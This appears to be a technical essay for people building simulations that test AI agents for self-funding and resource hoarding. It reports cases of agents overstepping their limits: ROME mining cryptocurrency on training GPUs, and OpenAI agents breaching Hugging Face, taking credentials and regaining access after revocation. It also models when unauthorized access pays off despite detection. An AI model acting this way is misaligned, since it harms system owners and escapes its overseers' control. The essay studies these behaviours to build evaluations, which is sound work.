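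A builder also shouldn't take an agent's word for its finances. In one message, the chief executive reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The real gap was $63.55 larger. A simulation should keep the figures agents report separate from the balances in its ledger.

People were still essential throughout the second phase. They stocked the shelves, and a human had to be involved in every purchase because Claudius had no access to a payment interface. An employee also had to stop the agents from signing a contract for the future delivery of onions, which US law forbids. A self-funding agent would have to pay for this help or do without it.

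Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. This shows people are willing to fund such businesses and shop at them. The businesses may still be losing money after paying for compute and human help, since a sponsor can keep an unprofitable shop open.

### What happened with ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from an Alibaba-affiliated team, reports that an agent used compute for cryptocurrency mining without permission. The agent was ROME, a model that writes code and uses software tools. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers, some of it consistent with mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but when they compared the alert times with their training records, the traffic matched episodes in which the agent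 was running code.

The report says that the agent diverted GPU capacity from training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised costs. None of the prompts asked for mining, and the tasks didn't require it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the agent only as "attempting" to mine, while the report says that it did divert the GPUs.

The account of the incident doesn't specify how many GPU-hours the agent diverted, whether it received any coins or whether it tried to spend them. The incident is evidence that an agent may start an unauthorized conversion during training, but not that an agent has covered its own costs by mining.

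It also shows why the builder has to record who pays for each resource. At the invented rate of 15 cents an hour, mining on a chip rented for $3.00 loses money. But if the training team pays the rent, the agent still keeps the 15 cents. A simulation that gives agents free compute and allows mining has the same flaw, and the agents may mine simply because it's free money. The builder also needs to model the risk of discovery separately, because it changes the value of any income from unauthorized access.

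### Does revenue limit a self-funding agent?

In 2024 METR examined rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves and operate outside anyone's control, and found no decisive barrier to it. Qu and colleagues, however, see only limited evidence that agents can currently support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and no comprehensive benchmark that measures both revenue and operating cost.

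The two positions are compatible, since self-funding can be possible, with no decisive barrier to it, even though nobody has shown it. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents in the near term. They concede that costs may exceed revenue for now, but argue that an agent needs to make a profit only in a narrow field or some of the time, and that falling costs will widen its options.

The point about occasional profit is persuasive if the agent can pause cheaply. The data-analysis business could wait 111 days for better work on $1,000, because it would only have to pay for its $9-a-day server. An agent tied to a yearly GPU contract couldn't wait that long on the same money.

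Profit in a narrow field may not last, because other agents can enter it. At 10% acceptance, a fall in the job price from $20 to $16 would cut the business's revenue from $3.60 to $2.88 per GPU-hour, below the rent. Qu and colleagues expect agents that copy themselves cheaply to push down pay for standardized digital work, but they don't apply this to the agents' own income, which the same competition would reduce.

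Agents can already earn small amounts. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They also mention a model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a full week. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give a real profit, because they describe different systems and come from people with something to promote. But they do show that revenue and cost can be similar, in which case a modest change in either decides whether the agent survives.

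Later evidence has strengthened the case that revenue is not a lasting barrier. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited the 2.5% result from the Remote Labor Index to support their doubts, but the best score is now more than six times as high. Payment has also become easier. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, the x402 protocol processed millions of transactions between agents within months of its launch, though these could be agents' spending rather than profit.

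Sustained profit remains in doubt because none of the newer results shows an agent covering all its costs for months without a sponsor. In Epoch AI's tests, the best models still fall short of an employee's standard. Demand is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. If clients increasingly use AI to do simple jobs themselves, an agent may find fewer buyers for the work it does best.

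Qu and colleagues point out that a self-funding agent may still depend on one hosting provider or one account that requires an identity. Closing that account stops the agent, however much money it has. A simulation of self-funding therefore needs a chance of losing the account as well as a break-even condition. Without that chance, every profitable agent survives indefinitely, and its growing balance may look like a drive to accumulate when the simulation just has no way to stop the agent.

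## Modeling access that loses value when it is detected

If a simulation lets agents use someone else's accounts, the builder has to decide how long the access lasts and what the agent loses when the owner notices. How soon an agent loses an account depends on how it got the account and what it does with it.

### Granted permissions and unauthorized credentials

A granted permission comes from someone entitled to give it, such as a marketplace that approves a seller. A credential used without authority, such as another customer's password, works only until somebody notices or a routine password change makes it useless. Both are gates because conversions require them but don't use them up. They differ in how they end and whether the agent can pass them on.

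| | Granted permission | Credential used without authority |
|---|---|---|
| How it ends | The issuer revokes it, or it expires | The owner or provider discovers the use, or it expires |
| Transfer | Usually forbidden | Possible, but the seller may keep a copy |
| What the agent loses | The access, and perhaps a deposit | The access, perhaps its gains, and perhaps its legitimate accounts |

An account can be authorized for one conversion but not another. ROME, the Alibaba-affiliated team's agent, was allowed to run code on its training machines but not to mine cryptocurrency there. The simulation should therefore record authorization separately for each conversion, because a single label on the account would miss cases like this.

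### The hazard model

Suppose some unauthorized access earns r dollars a day at a normal level of use. An agent that uses it u times as intensively earns r × u a day. The detection hazard is a + b × u per day, where a is the risk that doesn't depend on use and b is the extra risk from each unit of use. If the agent is detected, it loses the access and a further L dollars, which might be a deposit or the value of its other accounts.

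If the hazard stays constant, the average time until discovery is one divided by the hazard. An agent that keeps using the access until then can expect:

```
value = r·u / (a + b·u) − L
```

The table uses illustrative values of r = $100, a = 0.05 and b = 0.15.

| Use (u) | Hazard per day | Average days until discovery | Value if L = 0 | Value if L = $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 | $500 | −$100 |
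| 2 | 0.35 | 2.9 | $571 | −$29 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.0 | $600 | $0 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.6 | $645 | $45 |

Doubling use from 1 to 2 raises expected earnings by only 14%, because the agent earns twice as much a day but keeps the access for a little over half as long. Expected earnings can't exceed r/b, or $667, at any level of use, so a loss above $667 makes the access unprofitable.

A loss of $600 makes light use unprofitable but leaves a small profit for an agent that uses the access at more than three times the normal intensity. If agents either leave such access alone or use it heavily, the size of the penalty may explain why.

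The formula also assumes that each extra unit of use adds the same risk. If the hazard were 0.05 + 0.15 × u², the access would be worth $500 at u = 1 but $308 at u = 2, and the best level of use would be about 0.6. A builder rarely has the data to choose between linear and quadratic hazards, so it makes sense to run the simulation with both.

A simulation with one-day steps has to convert the hazard into a daily probability, 1 − e^−(a + b·u), which is 18.1% at u = 1. Using the hazard itself as the probability would give 110% at u = 7. Income also depends on the order of events within a day. At u = 1 and with no further loss, the agent earns $552 on average if each day's income arrives before the check for discovery, and $452 if it arrives afterwards.

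### Stopping early and expiry

If the agent stops after T days and nobody can discover the use later, the value becomes:

```
value = [ r·u / (a + b·u) − L ] × (1 − e^(−(a + b·u)·T))
```

The second factor, the chance of discovery within T days, is always positive, so stopping early can't turn an expected loss into an expected profit. With L = $600 and u = 1, the agent earns $100 a day but runs a 0.2 daily risk of losing $600, so it loses $20 a day on average while it continues. Stopping after three days reduces the expected loss from $100 to $45, and never starting reduces it to zero.

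Stopping early makes more sense if the agent also loses its past earnings when it is discovered. Suppose the owner can recover everything the agent earned, but only by discovering it before it stops. An agent that continues until discovery then ends up with nothing. At u = 1, the agent does best to stop after five days, which leaves it with $184 on average.

The same formula covers access that expires after T days. If L is zero and the access lasts three days, it is worth $226 at u = 1 and $371 at u = 2, so doubling use adds 65% to its value instead of 14%. A short expiry limits what an agent can gain but gives it more reason to hurry. A burst of use just before a password change may therefore be only a response to the deadline.

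Everything the agent has loses its value when the simulation ends. Suppose the data-analysis business makes $90 a day at 10% acceptance, and discovery would permanently close its seller's account. Early in a thirty-day run, the account is worth far more than the $500 the agent could expect from unauthorized access, but its value falls as fewer selling days remain. At u = 1, unauthorized use becomes more profitable than abstaining about 3.7 days before the end, when the remaining business profit and the remaining income from the access together fall below $500. A builder can avoid this effect by continuing the simulation well past the period being measured, without telling the agent when measurement stops.

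### When one discovery cancels several holdings

With the example's numbers, five independent credentials are worth $2,500 at u = 1 before any further loss. If the owner discovers one and cancels all five, together they are worth $500, the same as one. They earn $500 a day in total, but the hazard is five times as high, so they last one day on average.

An accumulation finding that counts credentials can therefore exaggerate what an agent holds. The simulation should group credentials that would be lost together, and the reviewer should count both groups and credentials. If a group includes the agent's legitimate accounts, L should include their value.

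Revocation may also be temporary. If the agent regains the access four times out of five at no cost, the $500 becomes $2,500, because the agent gets five rounds of use on average. If each discovery costs $600, the $100 loss likewise becomes $500. The simulation has to model cancelling a credential separately from closing the route by which the agent obtained it.

### What stolen credentials are worth

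Market evidence suggests that a model greatly overvalues a stolen credential if it uses the balance of the account behind it. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio examined why criminals offered stolen credentials so cheaply on open chat channels. The security company Symantec had found card numbers on offer for $0.50 to $12, even when the available balance was several thousand dollars. Another report described an exchange that valued 40,000 financial accounts, with a face value of $10 million, at less than $500, or about a cent per account.

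Herley and Florêncio argue that these channels were a market for lemons, where buyers can't tell good products from bad. A seller may take the money and deliver nothing, or sell the same credential to several buyers who then compete for one balance. Suppose credentials' values to their sellers are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each is worth 50% more to buyers. At a price of $60, only sellers whose credentials are worth $60 or less to them will sell. Those credentials are worth $30 on average to their sellers, so a buyer will pay at most $45. The same problem arises at any other price, so no trade takes place even though every credential is worth more to buyers than to its seller.

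Fear of fraud explains only part of the discount, since a thief who could easily empty a $2,000 account would have no reason to sell the password for $12. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explain that emptying accounts is hard because the account holder can disown any transfer made with a stolen password, and the bank can then reverse it. In the US, Regulation E guarantees that consumers get back money stolen this way.

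Thieves therefore depend on mules, often unwitting people who receive the reversible transfer and forward the money irreversibly. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. *Phishing and Money Mules*, by the same two researchers, concludes that the shortage of mules appears to limit online fraud more than the supply of credentials does.

In a conversion graph, this shortage limits the capacity of the arrow from access to money. If an agent holds 100 credentials but can complete only two withdrawals before the credentials expire, the other 98 add almost nothing to what it can collect. A simulation that lets an agent withdraw the whole balance in one step leaves out the scarcest input in the process.

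The value of a credential may depend on who holds it, so some holders could earn more than these low prices. Herley and Florêncio think the open channels were the bottom tier of the trade, where newcomers dealt with cheats, while organized groups avoided the risk of fraud by trading with partners they knew. The prices are also more than fifteen years old, and most are asking prices, so they are evidence for a large discount but not for its current size.

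Builders should also avoid counting the same risk twice. A market price of $12 for access to an account holding $2,000 already reflects the chance that the password fails, the bank reverses the transfer or someone catches the buyer. If the simulation values the credential at $12, it shouldn't discount it for those risks again. If it models each withdrawal separately, it should start from the $2,000 balance and apply the risks as they arise.

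### Access that yields compute

The evidence on bank passwords applies only partly to access that gives an agent computing power. Unlike a bank transfer, a calculation can't be reversed by the provider once it has run. An agent that needs compute for its own work can also use it directly, without a mule or a buyer.

An agent that wants money still has to sell something. Herley and Florêncio cite a study of a botnet, a network of computers under an intruder's control, that sent 350 million spam emails in 26 days. The campaign made 28 sales, which brought in $2,731.88. It used about 75,000 machines, so it earned about 50 cents per machine per year, while the commonly quoted rental rate was $1 per machine per day. The operators had plenty of computing power but few customers. However, those were ordinary computers sending spam, and a modern GPU can do work that people pay much more for.

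In the running example, $100 a day buys 33 GPU-hours at $3.00 each. Suppose unauthorized access provides the same 33 hours a day at u = 1, and discovery takes five days on average. The value of this access to the agent depends on how it would use the hours.

| The agent's position | Value per day | Value until discovery, before L |
|---|---|---|
| It would otherwise buy the hours | $100 | $500 |
| It uses them for jobs at 5% acceptance | $60 | $300 |
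| It can only mine cryptocurrency | $5 | $25 |
| It already has more hours than it can use | $0 | $0 |

The agent with 450 unused hours is in the last position as long as it has no extra customers. If it took more compute, income from jobs wouldn't explain it, so a reviewer would have better evidence of hoarding. At 5% acceptance, an agent without a stock of hours does have an incentive to take more compute, because free hours would make its loss-making jobs profitable.

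The detection hazard may also differ between bank accounts and compute. Whoever pays for the machines may notice a higher bill or slower work, which suggests that the hazard rises with use, but the evidence on stolen passwords doesn't show how steeply. The builder needs separate values of a and b for each.

### The Hugging Face incident as a conversion case

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. They gained several resources during the search.

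| What the agents used | What they obtained |
|---|---|
| Compute for running the models | Unintended internet access |
| Internet access | 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that allowed changes |
| Hugging Face access | Running code on dozens of servers, more credentials and limited private data |
| Their own expertise | Help from other agents, with work and compute pooled across separate tests |

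In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the models used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to reach the open internet. The agents thus converted compute into access, then used that access to get more of both. They also used four accounts on other services: one to relay data, one to store it, and two that they only read from. Neither OpenAI's statements nor Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes any sale or payment, so the case can't be used to estimate the rate at which agents can turn stolen access into money.

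The agents tried to convert their extra access into a higher test score, but it brought no improvement. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the correct flag, which they had worked out from public code. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked whether an agent found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

The agents took more access than their task required, but why they did so is less certain. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Its later account adds that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access and credentials that might help the group. In the first explanation, the agents were mistaken about what access could get them, while the second looks more like accumulation for its own sake. An agent that believes a false conversion rate can gather useless resources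 because it expects them to be useful, so a simulation needs to record what each agent believes about the rates.

### How discovery ended the access

According to The Decoder, the agents carried out about 17,600 actions at Hugging Face over two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and closed the flaws that let the agents in. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution. The agents therefore lost many holdings of access after a single detection, including some they may never have used.

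Discovery at OpenAI was slower and came in stages. Agents first reached the internet on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The security team opened an incident on July 5, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, but its leaders didn't recognize what the agents were doing. By July 8, OpenAI had rebuilt the affected system and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents regained internet access the same day. OpenAI stopped the tests in response to an alert on July 19 and later deactivated the model mainly responsible.

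The time to discovery is therefore a few days, 40 days or 54 days, depending on which event counts as discovery. Only the event at 54 days stopped the agents permanently. A simulation that ends all access as soon as one monitor raises an alarm would make discovery much more effective than it was here. The builder can instead give each system its own probability of detecting the agents, and model separately how long people take to understand the alert and respond.

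The two companies also had to connect their findings. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face could end the agents' access to its own systems without knowing who ran them, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves.

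These dates can't determine the hazard in a general model. If the hazard at Hugging Face was constant, a single duration of two and a half days gives an estimate of 0.4 a day, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.5. The dates also can't separate a from b, because that requires cases with different levels of use. Collections of incident reports help, but they usually give the median time to discovery rather than the hazard. If the hazard is constant, it equals 0.693 divided by the median, so a median of ten days gives 0.069 a day. The true hazard is probably lower, because such reports omit incidents that nobody has discovered.

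### When a stated penalty does not deter

The hazard model predicts what an agent would do if it compared the expected gains and losses correctly, which language models may not do. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models act as investors in a simulated social network. In each round, an agent read about a news event, chose one of several memes and picked a community to post it in. The agent earned karma, a score based on votes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or false claims about a public figure.

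In the main experiments, the network removed 30% of harmful posts. A harmful meme with a base score of b earned 6b if it stayed up in the right community and lost 4b if the network removed it, so its expected payoff was 3b. A good harmless meme with the same base score earned 6b. Harmful memes had slightly higher base scores, but the best one still had a lower expected payoff than the best harmless one in all 98 events tested. The agents knew that harmful posts risked removal but didn't see the payoff formula.

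The models still often chose harmful memes. GPT-5.1 did so 39% of the time in the low-pressure version and 61% of the time when the prompt combined a high karma target with a threat of elimination and other pressure. The average increase across the ten models was 14.8 percentage points.

In a tournament among the ten models, agents chose a harmful meme 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal and 63.3% of the time after a round with one. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removals failed to deter. The comparison can't show that removals made agents choose harmful memes more often, because models that post more of them also tend to have more removals. If each model had kept its overall tournament rate regardless of removals, the differences between models alone would have produced a gap of about five points. Explaining the rest would require a comparison within each model.

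A better test of the penalty raised the stated removal risk from 30% to 50%. The share of harmful choices went from 30.3% to 36.4% under neutral conditions and from 40.4% to 42.6% under full pressure. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. At the higher risk, harmful choices earned an average of 504 karma, compared with 3,076 for other choices.

The agents did respond somewhat to the risk, however. When the team lowered it from 30% to 20% for four models, harmful choices under pressure rose by 8 to 17 points, while choices under low pressure barely changed. Cutting a small penalty may therefore affect behavior even where raising it has no visible effect.

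The threat of elimination had a clearer effect. In a matched experiment with three models, adding a rule that eliminated agents below a karma target raised harmful choices by 9.2 points, even when the rule was worded calmly. Telling agents to maximize karma, without that threat, did not raise them. A simulation that shuts down agents when they run out of money may also push them toward risky access, so the builder should test the shutdown rule separately from the penalty for discovery.

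*MemeEconomy* is only indirect evidence about credentials. An agent whose post is removed loses karma on that post but can post again in the next round with the same account. If a stolen credential is discovered, the agent loses that access and may lose other access too. *MemeEconomy* also fixes the removal risk per harmful post, whereas the hazard model lets risk grow with use. Safety training may also make models treat an offensive joke very differently from a break-in.

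A builder can test the penalty by giving agents the example's access at u = 1 and changing only the stated loss. The access is worth $200 on average with a loss of $300, and −$500 with a loss of $1,000. If the agents understand the terms but use the access equally often in both cases, the larger loss isn't deterring them, and the builder can't assume that the risk of detection restrains them.

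## Valuing mixed holdings in one unit

Once each conversion has a rate, a reviewer can put a value on everything an agent holds. An accumulation finding usually needs this value, because it rests on a comparison with another agent, with the agent's own starting balance or with what its task required. But several methods of calculating the value are reasonable, and they can give different answers about which of two agents has more.

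Suppose agent A in the running example, at 5% acceptance, has $900 and 100 GPU-hours, while agent B has no money and 450 GPU-hours. Both have a cloud account and a seller's account. A GPU-hour costs $3.00 to buy and brings in $1.80 on average when an agent uses it for jobs.

| Measure | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | Money + $3.00 × GPU-hours | $1,200 | $1,350 |
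| Liquidation value | Money + $1.80 × GPU-hours | $1,080 | $810 |
| Compute the holdings can fund | GPU-hours + money / $3.00 | 400 GPU-hours | 450 GPU-hours |

B has more by replacement cost and in compute, but A has more by liquidation value. Only B could run a large calculation that needs 420 GPU-hours. If the agents needed $1,000 to pay a bill, only A could expect to raise it, with about a 94% chance compared with about 6% for B.

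### What each measure is good for

Replacement cost is the money needed to buy the same holdings now. It suits a reviewer who wants to know how much of a budget an agent has spent on its current holdings, or what it would cost to put another agent in the same position. It overstates what an agent can do with things that are hard to use or sell. For example, hours that expire tonight still count at $3.00 each. Some holdings, such as a stolen password, have no ordinary purchase price.

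Liquidation value is what the holdings would bring if converted now. To estimate it, the reviewer has to state how long the agent has to convert them. Because of the marketplace's daily limit, B could raise only $270 in one day and would need three working days to raise its full $810. If both agents lost their seller's accounts, A's holdings would still be worth $900, but B's would be worth nothing.

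Liquidation value can understate what an agent is able to do. An agent with no customers and 10,000 hours of compute credit that it can't transfer has a liquidation value of zero, but it could still run a program on one chip for more than a year. A low liquidation value is therefore little reassurance to anyone worried that an AI system will gather the means to keep operating.

Measuring the holdings by the compute they can fund addresses that worry more directly, but the figure is accurate only if the agent can buy at the stated price. When providers are sold out, A has 100 hours instead of 400.

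In this example, the compute measure is replacement cost divided by $3.00, so the two measures always rank agents the same way at any one moment. They can show different changes over time only if the price changes. Reporting both for a single day is therefore not an independent check on a result.

### The value of one more unit

A shadow price is the gain in a stated goal from having one more unit of a resource:

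```
shadow price of a resource =
    best result with one more unit − best result with current holdings
```

The marginal value of a GPU-hour shows whether the agent had a reason to buy the last hour it bought, which matters a lot in hoarding tests. If the goal is to end with as much money as possible, the agent should not buy another GPU-hour at 5% acceptance, because the hour costs $3.00 and adds at most $1.80.

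At 10% acceptance, the shadow price of a dollar can exceed $1. For an agent with almost no cash and thirty days left, it is about $6.19 because of the profitable loop, and it falls to $1 once the agent reaches the marketplace's limit.

Shadow prices are unsuitable for valuing a whole stock. With two working days left, B can't use its last GPU-hour, so that hour is worth nothing, but its 450 GPU-hours together still bring in $540. Shadow prices are also of little use for goals with a threshold. If the goal is to have at least 420 GPU-hours, one more hour helps neither agent, because B already has enough and A is 20 hours short.

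### Averaging over many goals

All of these measures favor some uses of resources over others. A reviewer may not know what the agent wants, or may worry about resources precisely because they help with so many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, therefore define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over them:

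```
POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]
```

Here s is the agent's current state, and R is a goal, written as a reward for being in each state. V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward, with later rewards discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

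If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

We can apply a simplified version to A and B. Suppose half of all goals are to reach an amount of money between $0 and $1,500, and half are to reach an amount of compute between 0 and 500 GPU-hours, with every target in each range equally likely. If returns always equal their average, A can meet 72% of the money goals and 80% of the compute goals, or 76% overall. B can meet 54% of the money goals and 90% of the compute goals, or 72% overall. But if only a quarter of the goals are about money, B does better, meeting 81% to A's 78%.

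The choice of goals determines which agent has more power. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. They also prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, some states have at least as much POWER as others for most distributions of goals. A builder who can't show such a symmetry should publish the list of goals and try a second list.

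### Why neither agent is simply richer

The measures disagree because neither agent can turn its holdings into the other's, not because any measure is flawed. To match B's compute, A would need another 350 GPU-hours, which cost $1,050, but it has only $900. To match A, B would have to keep 100 hours and raise $900 from the other 350, which bring in only $630.

Holdings like these are only partly ordered. An agent with $500 and 100 GPU-hours has less than A by any sensible measure, but A and B have no clear ranking.

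Kabanov (1999), in *Hedging and liquidation under transaction costs in currency markets*, studied the same problem for traders who hold several currencies and pay a cost whenever they exchange one for another. In the model that grew out of this work, a portfolio may include debts, which count as negative amounts. A portfolio is solvent if its owner can eliminate every negative amount by exchanging currencies, without adding funds. The set of solvent portfolios is called the solvency cone. It is a cone because doubling a solvent portfolio gives another solvent one, as long as costs are proportional to the amount traded.

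For an agent with m dollars and c GPU-hours, where either may be negative, the cone in the running example has two conditions:

```
m + 1.80·c ≥ 0     and     m + 3.00·c ≥ 0
```

An agent that owes money and has hours must be able to pay the debt at the $1.80 it gets for using each hour. An agent that owes hours and has money must be able to buy them at $3.00 each. Adding more resources adds more conditions of the same form. *Superhedging under Proportional Transaction Costs in Continuous Time* (2025) describes the cone of portfolios that meet such conditions using a finite list of weights, each of which must give the portfolio a value of at least zero.

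To compare two agents, the reviewer subtracts one set of holdings from the other and checks whether the difference is solvent. A minus B is $900 and a debt of 350 hours. Buying those hours at $3.00 each leaves −$150. B minus A is 350 hours and a debt of $900. Selling the hours at $1.80 each leaves −$270. Neither difference is solvent, so the reviewer cannot rank the two agents.

Roux and Zastawniak (2011), in *American and Bermudan options in currency markets with proportional transaction costs*, show which prices are consistent with a given set of exchange rates. In the example, these run from $1.80 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Liquidation value uses the bottom of this range and replacement cost the top. A and B have equal value at $2.57, so a builder who picks a single "fair" price also decides which is worth more. A is worth more at the midpoint of the range, $2.40, while B is worth more at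 the $2.74 per hour that neocloud customers paid for an H100 in October.

At 10% acceptance no consistent price exists, because an hour would have to be worth at least the $3.60 it earns and at most the $3.00 it costs. The search for negative loops finds this same profitable loop. With such a loop, the value of an hour depends on the limits and the time left, so the builder has to calculate what each agent can reach by the deadline.

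Per-unit costs that grow with the size of a trade cause a milder problem. Pennanen and Penner (2008), in *Hedging of claims with physical delivery under convex transaction costs*, extend Kabanov's model to such markets, where the solvent portfolios need not form a cone. Selling twice the holdings may bring in less than twice the money, so a reviewer has to value the whole stock in one calculation instead of multiplying one hour's price by 450.

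### A general theory of what converts into what

The same structure appears outside finance. *A mathematical theory of resources* (Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens, 2014) presents a framework that covers chemicals, heat, communication channels and entangled quantum states. The framework starts from a single relation, whether one resource can be converted into another. If x converts into y and y into z, then x converts into z. The framework also covers gates such as the seller's account, which it calls catalysts.

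A measure of resources in this theory is a monotone, a number that no allowed conversion can increase. Replacement cost, liquidation value and fundable compute are all monotones on average at 5% acceptance, so buying an hour and then using it does not, on average, increase any of the three. If a reviewer sees one of these measures rise at constant prices, the agent was lucky, received something from outside or found a conversion that the builder missed.

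Coecke and colleagues stress that the conversion relation is more fundamental than any measure of it. When some pairs of resources can't be converted in either direction, no single measure determines the relation, and two valid measures may rank such a pair in opposite ways, as happens with A and B.

Fritz (2015), in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, makes it a basic principle not to give each resource a unique number for its value. Lead, for example, is useful in batteries and a nuisance because it is toxic. He also derives a formula for the best rate at which many copies of x can become copies of y:

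```
best rate from x to y = lowest value of f(x) / f(y) over all additive measures f
```

An additive measure is a monotone under which two holdings together are worth the sum of their separate values. In the example, the additive measures are the totals at each price between $1.80 and $3.00 per hour. The rate from A to B is lowest at $3.00, where it is 1,200/1,350, or 0.89. The rate from B to A is lowest at $1.80, where it is 810/1,080, or 0.75. Nine agents like A could therefore pool their holdings and equip eight agents like B, while four agents like B could equip only three like A. Converting from A to B and back therefore loses a third of the original holdings.

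If holdings had one true value, the two rates would multiply to exactly 1. Fritz gives conditions under which a single value exists, but calls its existence an extremely strong requirement for resources as they stand. In the example, a single value would exist only if the acceptance rate were at the break-even level of 8.3% and delays and limits didn't matter.

### When the price moves and the holdings do not

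Valuing holdings in a single unit can also make them appear to grow when only a price has changed. For example, the price of a GPU-hour might rise from $3.00 to $4.00 while A and B do nothing and customers pay the same as before for jobs.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | $1,200 → $1,300 | $1,350 → $1,800 |
| Liquidation value | $1,080 → $1,080 | $810 → $810 |
| Compute the holdings can fund | 400 → 325 GPU-hours | 450 → 450 GPU-hours |

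B appears to have accumulated $450 when holdings are valued at replacement cost, and A appears to have lost almost a fifth of its wealth when they are valued in compute. Actual prices move enough for this to matter. The hourly cost of a Blackwell chip doubled between February and May 2026, so an agent that held a fixed stock of Blackwell hours would have doubled its measured wealth without buying anything.

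The remedy is to value the holdings on both dates at the same prices. Economists call the result a quantity index. Suppose A had spent $600 on 200 more hours before the price rose, and ended with $300 and 300 hours. At each date's own price, the replacement cost of A's holdings rose 25%, from $1,200 to $1,500. At the old price of $3.00, the holdings were worth $1,200 both before and after, so A accumulated nothing.

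At the new price of $4.00, however, the same change takes A from $1,300 to $1,500, a rise of 15%. The Laspeyres index uses the starting prices, and the Paasche index uses the final prices. They differ here because A moved into the resource that became more expensive. Fisher's index, the square root of their product, gives a rise of 7.4%.

Starting prices are the better default for a hoarding test because they don't credit the agent with a price rise it didn't cause. A large gap between the two indices is still a reason to check the log, since the agent may have speculated by buying early in expectation of the rise. A fixed-price index also needs a starting price for everything in the holdings, so a chip that becomes available halfway through a run has to be listed separately.

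### The case for counting in compute

In *ClawCoin*, a proposal for a digital currency tied to the price of AI models, Li and colleagues argue that agents should keep their accounts in compute because they can't operate without paying for inference. A dollar balance doesn't show how much work an agent can still do, because the price of that work changes. Li and colleagues call the amount of standardized work that a balance can fund its "execution capacity".

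The unit is based on a price index for a fixed basket of requests. For each kind of request, the index multiplies a set number of input and output tokens by each vendor's prices. It then takes the median across the vendors of each model, averages over models and smooths the result. Using the median limits the effect of a single false price. When one vendor in five overstated its input price by 50%, an index based on the mean rose by 11.8%, compared with 1.9% for one based on the median. Someone building a simulation that needs a price for compute could copy the index design without the currency.

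Li and colleagues tested the unit in a simulator where the price of compute drifted and sometimes jumped. They scaled a fixed balance so that it would fund 1,000 units of work without these shocks.

| Unit of account | Average capacity | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 918 | 24.7% |
| Dollars, with each agent keeping a private compute index | 987 | 6.8% |
| ClawCoin | 1,000 | 1.9% |

This result follows almost directly from the design. A coin whose dollar value tracks the price of compute will buy a steady amount of compute, and the paper says that capacity stays constant "by construction". The team was also testing its own proposal, using synthetic prices.

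They also ran a market of eight agents for 500 rounds. Four agents survived when they used dollars, five when they added private indices and six when they used the coin. The results table gives no error bars, and two extra survivors out of eight could easily be luck. Agents' median balance fell by 18.7% in the dollar market and grew by 6.8% in the coin market, but the paper defines each balance in the market's own unit, so the percentages may not be comparable.

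In a hoarding test, compute is the right unit for measuring how long an agent could keep running without help, but a poor one for an agent that needs money for other things, such as wages. Price changes also distort the measure. If the price of a GPU-hour fell from $3.00 to $2.00, A's holdings would rise from 400 to 550 GPU-hours, and an agent that had only kept its savings would appear to be stockpiling compute. The index doesn't account for quality either, so it counts an hour of a weak model the same as an equally expensive hour of a strong one.

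### How existing benchmarks keep score

Benchmarks in which agents run a business have already had to choose a unit, and the choice affects how leftover stock counts. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, has models run a simulated vending machine and scores them on net worth, which is the sum of cash, money still in the machine and unsold products at their wholesale price. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, scores only the money balance after a simulated year.

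A would score $1,200 and B $1,350 under the net-worth rule, but $900 and $0 under the cash rule. An agent scored on net worth loses nothing by leaving stock unsold at the end, so 450 leftover hours are weak evidence of hoarding. An agent scored on cash has a strong reason to use or sell its stock before the deadline, so keeping 450 usable hours would be stronger evidence of hoarding if it knew the rule.

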